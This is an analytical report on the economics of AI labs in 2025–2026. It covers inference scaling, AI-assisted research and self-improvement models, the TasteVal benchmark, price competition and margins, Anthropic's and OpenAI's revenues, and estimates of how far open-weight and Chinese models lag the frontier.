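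On the Elo scale, a 400-point gap means that the stronger player wins about ten games for each loss. The 2,130 points that search added therefore correspond to odds of about 200,000 to one. Forty days of distillation produced a strong player that needed very little compute per move, but most of the program's strength still came from inference during play. A lab that succeeded with the same cycle would have a good model to sell that was cheap to run, along with a much better one that was expensive to run.

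If compute were the main limit, a rival with a tenth of the compute would have needed about 400 days to play the 29 million games that AlphaGo Zero played. It would have trailed for most of a year and then reached the same strength, because AlphaGo Zero's strength had already levelled off. More inference inside the lab gives a lasting lead only while further rounds keep improving the model.

### What changes for language models

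Go is unusually well suited to this cycle. A program can generate as many new positions as it needs, and every game has a clear winner, so the results correct errors in the search. To apply the cycle to language models, a lab needs a supply of tasks and a way to check the answers. Without a check, it would train each model on the previous one's mistakes.

Ord thinks the cycle may work in mathematics and coding but not elsewhere. The gains could level off quickly, each round could need a larger model or take too long, and the engineering could take years. He wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a lab use the method successfully on language models.

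There is better evidence that labs use parts of this cycle. DeepSeek completed one round, with a small gain, when it trained R1 on an earlier-stage model's correct answers, and OpenAI reportedly did something similar with o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning also closely resembles the cycle, because it repeatedly trains a model towards its own better attempts. In R1-Zero's training, though, the boost came only from comparing 16 ordinary attempts, which is much weaker than the search AlphaGo Zero used. Nobody has shown publicly that a lab can use a lot of compute to get a strong boost, repeat this for many rounds and keep gaining.

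Labs can also use inference to improve their pre-training text. Ord cites an estimate that the internet holds about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but good text seems to be scarce. A strong model with a large inference budget can add checked proofs and programs. It can also draft, edit and grade essays, or discard the worst of the existing text. The lab with the best model and the most spare inference would produce the best data, and rivals would have no direct way to get it.

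### Research agents and the labs' own figures

Labs also use inference to run agents that do some of the research work. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. Agents' token use across the company, including departments such as sales and marketing, grew about 22-fold. During internal testing, the average researcher using GPT-5.6 generated more than twice as many tokens a day as researchers ever had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that these numbers don't measure research progress.

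OpenAI also tests its models on AI research tasks, such as debugging research systems and making training faster. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship, scored 57.9% on the combined index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 56.3%, so most of the gain on these tests didn't require the largest model. In a separate post, OpenAI says Sol made several recent efficiency improvements to the company's serving systems and agent software on its own. Such improvements let a lab serve more customers with the same chips.

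Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training runs, from research. Claude has sped up coding so much that human review of its code now holds up the work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

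In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure. It reported that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic chose the definition and used its own models to rate the work. The rise is large enough to suggest a real change in how the company works, but it doesn't show how much faster the company is making progress, because some of the projects Claude leads may be small or ones that staff would otherwise have skipped.

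Anthropic's estimates of speed are more modest. Staff who answered a survey in the spring of 2026 reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take productivity gains roughly ten times as large as those it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate. Its author guesses that speeding up researchers' work about fivefold would be enough. If so, and if the fourfold gain is real, Anthropic would already be close to doubling its rate of progress.

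The staff may have overrated the help they were getting. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers, also estimating their own gains, reported 1.4 to 2 times.

### Testing judgement about experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests a narrower skill, deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The model under test describes each experiment to a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, so the model's programming ability has little effect on the result. The benchmark has eight unpublished AI research tasks. A similar task that Jaffe and Sherburn wrote but left out asks the model to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. Each run gets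 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip within a five-day limit, with no limit on the tokens the model can use.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human researchers and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Their compute multiplier is the chip time the best human needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed. If the human needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

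Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the human runs. But after the full 40 hours, its results were only about 14% better than the best human's, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months because newer models reach good answers much sooner, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

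More inference also seemed to help. Claude Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version that had to keep working between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, this version used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently as Opus 5 at maximum effort, and cost 53% more in total. It made numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment and searched the literature more widely. But the range for the 1.38 is 0.86 to 2.18, so we can't rule out from six tasks that the extra tokens had no effect. Opus 5.5 did about as well at a lower cost.

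The trade would look better in a larger experiment, because the cost of reasoning need not grow with the number of chips. At the benchmark's price of $2.50 per chip-hour, running 1,000 chips for 40 hours costs $100,000. A 1.38-fold gain in efficiency would save 11 of those hours, worth $27,500, for perhaps a few hundred dollars of extra tokens. Nobody has tested whether the gain holds at that scale. If it does, a lab with plenty of inference capacity can partly make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

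Rivals could do much the same with models they already have. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 had a multiplier of 0.59, level with GPT-5.6 Sol's and about a quarter of Opus 5.5's.

The benchmark is also easier than much of the work at leading labs, since each task has a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from models and found no component new to the research literature, but they found none in the human submissions either.

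In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep speeding up its own progress even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which adds to the lab's research effort and so leads to still better algorithms. Progress accelerates if each improvement in algorithms leads, through this loop, to a larger one.

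They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. From past data they estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, and that algorithms 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points. For those 0.065 points to raise research effort by another 1%, a full point has to raise it by

1% / 0.065 ≈ 15%.

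The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9%. To reach 15% a point, they would have had to become about 12 times as productive. The gap is probably wider, because the fourfold figure is likely too high and faster staff don't speed up research that is waiting for chips. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

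Even below the threshold, the loop amplifies other advantages. At 9% a point, a lab that raises its research effort by 1% through hiring or new chips eventually gets a further 0.56% from its better models, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A lab with 10% more people and chips than a rival would end up with algorithms about 23% more efficient, if the rates stayed constant and neither lab learned from the other.

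Experiments could slow the loop, because agents may propose ideas faster than chips can test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Some improvements are also limited by the hardware. For example, agents can at most double the speed of software that already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum. Progress may therefore be fast at first, as AI improves the parts of training that are easy to test, and then slow down once it depends on the other parts.

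Chips may also determine who benefits from a new idea. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pre-training by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 at small ones. If that pattern continues, a smaller rival could copy a leader's algorithm but gain less from it.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results make the loop look stronger. They calculate that better judgement about experiments adds about 15% to the useful output of experimental compute for each index point. In a lab where AI did all the research, this could push the loop past the threshold on most of Cunningham and colleagues' estimates. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would do so only on the higher estimates, and only if experiments took no more than about 30% of the budget. They probably take more than that at the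 largest labs. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. Outsiders can't do much better, because the labs publish almost nothing about what they spend on inference for research.

### Keeping a stronger model unreleased

A lab's internal model gives it an advantage in research only while rivals lack one as good. Once the lab sells the model, rivals can use it for their own work, and some may train on its answers even if the lab's terms forbid it. A lab that keeps its best model private can still use it to train a smaller one for sale. Ord adds that a lab could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing, which would leave rivals unsure what to aim for.

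In the invented example, suppose Alder keeps a new model to itself for six months and its research goes 1.3 times as fast. Alder makes 7.8 months of progress in six, so its lead over Birch grows by 1.8 months. When Birch gets an equally good model, the two labs move at the same speed again, but Alder keeps the extra 1.8 months, so its temporary advantage has produced a small, lasting one. If the model had doubled Alder's speed, the lead would have grown by six months. These gains would shrink if Birch could copy Alder's new methods faster than Alder had discovered them, as imitators usually did in Mansfield's data.

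Holding a model back also costs money. Alder earns nothing from customers who would have paid for it, and Birch may win them with a weaker model. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips, and a lab that delays a release slows that loop. But they note that labs currently fund most of their spending with investors' money. A lab could therefore keep a model to itself for longer than its sales alone would allow, if its investors believe the model is worth the wait.

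## Prices, margins and customers

A better model increases a lab's profit only if customers pay more for its answers than the extra compute costs, and only until a rival sells the same thing for less. How long that takes depends partly on how the lab's costs divide between building models and running them, and partly on what stops customers from leaving.

### Fixed costs and running costs

If a lab has fixed costs of F for research and training, sells q answers and pays a running cost of c for the inference behind each one, its average cost per answer is

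F/q + c.

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, each spend $100 million on a model, and Alder sells a billion answers while Birch sells 100 million. If each answer costs one cent to run, Alder's average cost is 11 cents and Birch's is $1.01, so Birch can't compete on price. If both labs instead spend $10 on inference per answer, the averages are $10.10 and $11, and Birch's is only 9% higher. This arithmetic supports Ord's suggestion that smaller companies may be able to compete when running costs make up most of the total.

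Fixed costs are still large because a lab also has to pay for research and for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use a large inference budget well. Running costs also differ between labs, since a lab with little traffic can't fill its batches, so each query costs it more.

Large firms can also get better terms on chips, because suppliers sign long contracts only with customers they expect to be able to pay. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. It has signed about $895 billion of long contracts, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, or roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

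Few companies could raise the money to back such promises. Anthropic raised $93.5 billion before fees in its November stock-market listing, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It was also raising $26 billion in a private share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But long contracts carry a risk that a small rival avoids, because Anthropic owes most of the contracted money even if customers leave. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

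### Why prices might fall to cost

When several firms sell an identical product, each can take the others' customers by charging slightly less. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each spend $2 to run an answer. If Alder charges $3, Birch can charge $2.99 and win every buyer, and the undercutting continues until both charge $2. Neither then earns anything towards the cost of training. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to remove the profit. If Birch's running cost is $2.50 instead, Alder can still profit by charging just under that and keeping almost 50 cents per answer.

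Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that AI inference fits the conditions for this paradox unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make frontier models that perform alike, and customers can see this in hundreds of public benchmarks. The labs have similar costs and can sell almost anywhere, and customers can switch easily using software that sends requests to any provider. Narayanan and Kapur expect the price of a token to approach the cost of producing it once larger training runs stop producing much better models.

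They also looked at six industries that built expensive infrastructure, including railways, telecoms and airlines. Most of the gains went to the businesses that used the infrastructure, and airlines typically keep only 2% to 4% of revenue as profit. Cloud computing and chip manufacturing did better. Cloud companies made it costly for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gained a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

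Narayanan and Kapur calculate that at a 5% net margin, recouping $4 trillion to $8 trillion of AI infrastructure in five years would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year. That is probably too pessimistic. Companies deduct equipment depreciation before calculating net profit, so those sales would already have paid for much of the hardware.

The main weakness in the argument is that a lab that cuts its price can take a rival's customers only if it has the chips to serve them, and by Epoch AI's estimates demand for tokens is growing faster than supply. SemiAnalysis expects scarce compute to keep the labs' margins high. Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will pass, which is plausible over a decade but doesn't mean it will end in the next two years. Their historical evidence is also open to dispute, since their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the low profits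 of railways, electricity and telecoms to regulation rather than competition.

### Products and switching costs

Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to sell products built on their models, such as coding tools, and eventually agents that work like employees. Buyers find it harder to compare or replace these than to switch models.

An agent that works with a company for a year accumulates saved conversations, documents, custom instructions and knowledge of how its teams operate. A rival's agent would have to start without them, even if its model were just as good. Anthropic launched an early product of this kind, Claude Tag, in June 2026. However, much of the data that would discourage customers from switching is stored in older business software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP, and common technical standards could make it easy to replace one agent with another.

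Multi-year contracts and prepaid credits can also keep customers, though experienced buyers will bargain for the right to leave. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already pay for, an advantage OpenAI and Anthropic can't match. Staff habits matter too, and users can become attached to a particular model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o but brought it back because users protested.

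Other ways of keeping customers have worked less well so far. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT did not create a large market that would tie users and developers to the company. Charging for results, such as a fee for each customer complaint an agent resolves, would let a lab earn more when its model is better, but the lab and its customers would have to agree on how to measure success. A lab paid this way would also have a reason to close complaints it hasn't fixed.

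Most of these advantages have little to do with how much inference a model uses. They are what Teece calls complementary assets, and Microsoft had some of them before it sold any AI.

### Who can charge for heavy inference

*Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies*, published in Interconnects in early 2025 by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, divides the market in two. General chatbots can follow Google and Facebook, which gather a huge audience because each extra user costs almost nothing, and then sell advertising. Chatbot users mostly don't know which questions deserve more compute, so the model should decide how much to use. Businesses and expert users can choose how much to spend for a better result, and will pay for the work.

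Lambert expects the expensive end of the market to rely on many parallel attempts and on better ways of checking them. He cites Noam Shazeer of Google, who put the price of a language model at a dollar per million tokens, about 100 times cheaper per token than a paperback book and at least a million times cheaper than a software engineer. That leaves a lot of room to spend more on each answer. But if another lab sells a similar answer, competition limits what a lab can charge, not the price of an engineer. Lambert suggests that high costs might also stop one company from winning the whole market, because each lab would have to concentrate on a few uses.

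Much of this has proved correct. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in November 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Businesses already provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Advertising, which ChatGPT introduced in February, was on course for $1 billion a year in August, about 2% of OpenAI's revenue. Lambert's guess that Anthropic could become the platform for agents was a good one. However, he imagined another company leading in code generation, and Anthropic's coding agent has driven much of its growth.

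Narayanan and Kapur relay his later prediction that frontier labs will let sales of direct model access decline to protect more profitable products. Customers doing the most advanced work would pay high prices for those products, and everyone else would use open models. Anthropic's figures partly fit this prediction. The share of its larger customers (those generating at least $100,000 a year) using both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications rose from about 30% at the end of 2025 to over 50% in the third quarter of 2026.

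Labs have also found it hard to price their highest settings. OpenAI sold o1's Pro mode in a subscription costing $200 a month, ten times the price of its ordinary paid plan, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was losing money on it because subscribers used it more than expected. With a flat fee, the heaviest users cost the most to serve but pay the same as everyone else. Charging by the token avoids this, but customers then risk a large bill for a wrong answer.

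### Prices and margins in 2026

Prices have fallen roughly as Narayanan and Kapur's argument implies. The investment research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That is a roughly sevenfold drop each year, within the range of most estimates based on test scores. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two of its other models.

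Open-weight models are even cheaper. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, a small enough gap that a customer could prefer Opus just because it makes fewer mistakes or needs fewer tokens.

Customers still pay more for Claude than for open models. On Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers therefore paid Anthropic, on average, at least about twice as much per token as they paid for open models.

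Anthropic's margins also remain well above what they would be if competition had pushed prices down to cost. Sacra, which researches private companies, calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic therefore kept 52% and then 42% of revenue after paying for all its compute, including research. It must have kept at least as much after paying only for the compute that served customers, although other costs of sale, such as cloud partners' fees, would reduce the gross margin. PitchBook (2026) had estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44% before Anthropic published its accounts. Enterprise software companies have had margins of 75% or more for decades, according to Narayanan and Kapur.

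Anthropic blamed the drop from 52% to 42% mainly on the expensive short-term compute. Demand had grown faster than the company could arrange cheap capacity. A leader that runs short of chips can lose margin without cutting its prices, so the drop doesn't show that price competition has started to reduce profits.

OpenAI's results look more like those of a company buying market share. Jin writes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to gain on Anthropic among business customers. It lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. Those losses include research and training costs, so they don't show whether OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to produce.

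### The revenue figures and how far to trust them

The table compares the two companies' latest results.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion, before stock pay |
| Operating margin, adjusted by each company | about 15% | −109% |
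| Annualised revenue | $81 billion at 31 October | about $50 billion in September |
| Where the figures come from | filing with the US securities regulator | documents and statements to investors, reported by the press |

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it is legally responsible for what it tells the regulator. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, notes that OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

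The revenues are not directly comparable. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, Anthropic may record $100 and OpenAI $80. Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than the table suggests, by an amount neither company has published.

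Annualised revenue is calculated by scaling up revenue from about the latest month to a full year, so it far exceeds actual sales when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's was just under $9 billion in November 2025, but Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts its revenue for the whole year at $4.59 billion. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from distillers, who use its models' outputs to train their own. Anthropic doesn't disclose the amount in its amended filing, and this income should fall if its defences against distillation work.

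Even with these corrections, OpenAI's larger supply of compute was not enough to keep it ahead of Anthropic in revenue. Epoch AI judged that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute during 2025. Yet in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's reported loss and margin imply revenue of about $6.7 billion. Anthropic overtook OpenAI by selling a coding agent that businesses wanted, then used its revenue and investors' money to buy more chips.

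### Many users and little revenue

Chinese companies have won users without earning much from them. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026 they made six of the ten most-used models, including the top five, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between providers. But Epoch AI found in October that China's six leading AI firms together earned only about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. If that share held in the third quarter, the six firms would have earned about $2.7 billion, compared with the two American companies' $27 billion.

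The tenfold price difference partly reflects different business models, so it does not measure what a lead of a few months is worth. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* describes a Chinese market where companies earn mainly through cloud platforms and project contracts, and often attract customers with free or very cheap offers. Subscriptions and paid access to models are the norm elsewhere. Cloud companies that host the Chinese labs' open-weight models also keep much of what users pay.

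Some buyers won't consider a Chinese provider at any price, because they handle sensitive data or work for a government. Buyers in China can't always choose an American provider either, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there. The American firms also have more chips to serve paying customers. Model quality is another part of the gap between American and Chinese firms, but nobody has published an estimate of how large a part.

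### What a lead of a few months earns

A customer stays with Alder as long as its better answers and the trouble of switching are worth more than the difference in price. If v is the value of an answer to the customer, p its price and s the cost of switching, spread over each answer, Alder can charge a premium of up to

p(Alder) − p(Birch) = v(Alder) − v(Birch) + s.

Suppose an answer from one lab, Alder, saves a customer $30 more than an answer from its rival, Birch, and switching would cost the customer the equivalent of $5 an answer. Alder can charge up to $35 more than Birch. If Birch matches Alder's model four months later, Alder can charge at most $5 more. At 100 million answers a month, the premium would earn Alder up to $14 billion in the first four months but only $2 billion in the next four. Alder can restore the difference by releasing a better model, or raise the switching cost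 by getting its product into customers' daily work before Birch catches up.

Anthropic's revenue seems to depend on both releasing new models and keeping up with rivals. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. This doesn't prove that customers would leave if Anthropic fell behind, because they may upgrade to each new Claude model without considering rivals. But growth slowed in the third quarter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's, to data-retention problems with Claude Fable and possibly to the season. He expected Claude Opus 5.5 to reverse the slowdown.

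A bank that can't let a supplier store its documents can't use a model that requires data retention, however well the model scores on benchmarks. Anthropic's revenue retention of about 900% means that its existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. This could reflect habit, a growing number of uses or satisfaction with the model, and financial results alone don't separate these causes.

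The Vercel figures suggest that switching is easy for at least some buyers, since the open models' share of text rose so quickly. But developers who use a routing service have already chosen to stay free to switch. A company that has built its approval procedures around one agent would probably switch more slowly.

### Who pays for the best answer

Whether a customer should buy the stronger setting depends mostly on what a correct answer is worth. If the setting raises the chance of success from 70% to 85% and costs $5 more per task, it pays off when a success is worth more than about $33 ($5 divided by 0.15). It isn't worth buying for a $2 product description. For a $2,000 software repair, the setting adds $300 in expected value, so the lab could charge far more than $5 extra before the customer refused.

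The customers with the most reason to pay are therefore those with valuable tasks that a model often fails, especially if they can check the result. They include software companies, security teams looking for flaws, and firms that trade against faster rivals. Demand for the highest settings should be strongest in this group, where Anthropic gained its revenue lead.

Several models already succeed nearly all the time at sorting emails, extracting data from invoices or answering routine questions, so customers choose the cheapest unless they have a reason to trust another supplier. Concern about cost is also pushing companies to look harder at which of their tasks belong in this category. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Altman called this concern "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which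 found that the expected value often hadn't arrived.

Buyers of legal analysis, strategy advice or writing often can't tell which of two answers is better, even afterwards. Narayanan and Kapur expect them to rely on reputation, as they do when choosing a lawyer. A lab with a trusted name could charge these customers more than a rival with a slightly better model could, and they might not notice if the lab's model fell a few months behind.

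## How far behind rivals have been

How much a lab earns from a lead depends on how long the lead lasts. Evaluators estimate this by measuring how far rivals lag behind the leader. In 2026 their estimates for the best Chinese and open-weight models ranged from about two months to about eight, and one evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave both figures.

### Measuring a lag

To measure how far a follower is behind the leader, an evaluator picks a level of performance and finds the time between the dates on which each reached it. The result for a single level can mislead because it depends on when each company happened to release a model, so evaluators average over many levels or dates.

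In an invented example, Alder releases three models in a year and Birch releases one.

| Model | Release | Public test | Private test, small budget | Private test, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | January | 70% | 30% | 34% |
| Alder 2 | May | 82% | 40% | 52% |
| Alder 3 | September | 90% | 50% | 75% |
| Birch 1 | October | 91% | 42% | 45% |

On the public test, Birch's model matches Alder 3 and is one month behind. On the private test with a small budget, it matches only Alder 2, so the lag is five months. Alder 2 gains more than it does from a large budget, so at that budget Birch's model matches only Alder 1 and the lag is nine months. If Birch had released the same model in August, it would have led on the public test, and the other two lags would have been three and seven months.

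Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and calculates the time since the world's best model was last no better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had been the first model to reach 150.0, on 7 August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level on 18 November 2025 with 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, or more than eight months behind counting from GPT-5's. No leader released a model that scored exactly 151.6, so neither date is clearly the right one.

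The scores are uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. To allow for this, Epoch AI re-estimates the index many times from resampled test results. It treats an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of those estimates, which is a generous rule.

### Open-weight models and the best closed models

By this method, open-weight models trailed by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, as Epoch AI reported at the time, and by four months between January and May 2026. The four-month lag becomes six months if the open-weight model has to score higher outright. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Four months is therefore a low estimate of the lag.

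In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that uses some tests developers have not seen, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. On the benchmarks CAISI had selected before seeing any results, CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

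CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best explain which models solved which tasks, then rescales θ so that 400 points means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 22% of the time. The gap varied widely between tests. Both models scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%.

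Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would have put it no more than two months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and level on hacking with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GLM-5.2 on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The model matched the best models from four months earlier on 70 short exercises. On simulated attacks on company networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by a developer writing as yaroslavvb (2026), puts the same model 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

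The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, depended heavily on the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers, ranked it first for building web interfaces and level with GPT-5.6 Sol on general text. A week later, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind on hacking. K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven.

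Later measurements also vary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October 2026. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, where the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October that the US–China gap had shrunk to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The 3% comes from scores on the LiveBench benchmark, 83.4 for an Anthropic model and 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The gap is wider when measured by mistakes, since DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a Mozilla estimate that put the gap at three to six months, which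 might widen to nine.

The table collects the main estimates in months.

| Source and test | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
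| AISI, hacking | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### The lead among the largest labs

The largest labs overtake one another much faster than this. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was seven weeks. Some gaps between leading models were too small to mean much. For example, xAI's Grok 4 scores 0.2 points above OpenAI's o3, but the uncertainty range for Grok 4's score is about ten points wide.

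It takes only one rival to end a seven-week stay at the top, so other large labs may take longer than that to catch up. The next table shows how many days each company needed to reach two score levels, based on scores Epoch AI published in May 2026 and without accounting for uncertainty.

| Company or group | GPT-5's level (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro's level (153.5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | first, 7 August 2025 | 23 days (GPT-5.2) |
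| Google | 103 days (Gemini 3 Pro) | first, 18 November 2025 |
| Anthropic | 182 days (Claude Opus 4.6) | 79 days (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Meta | 244 days (Muse Spark) | 141 days (Muse Spark) |
| Open-weight models | 256 days (Kimi K2.6) | not reached after 191 days |

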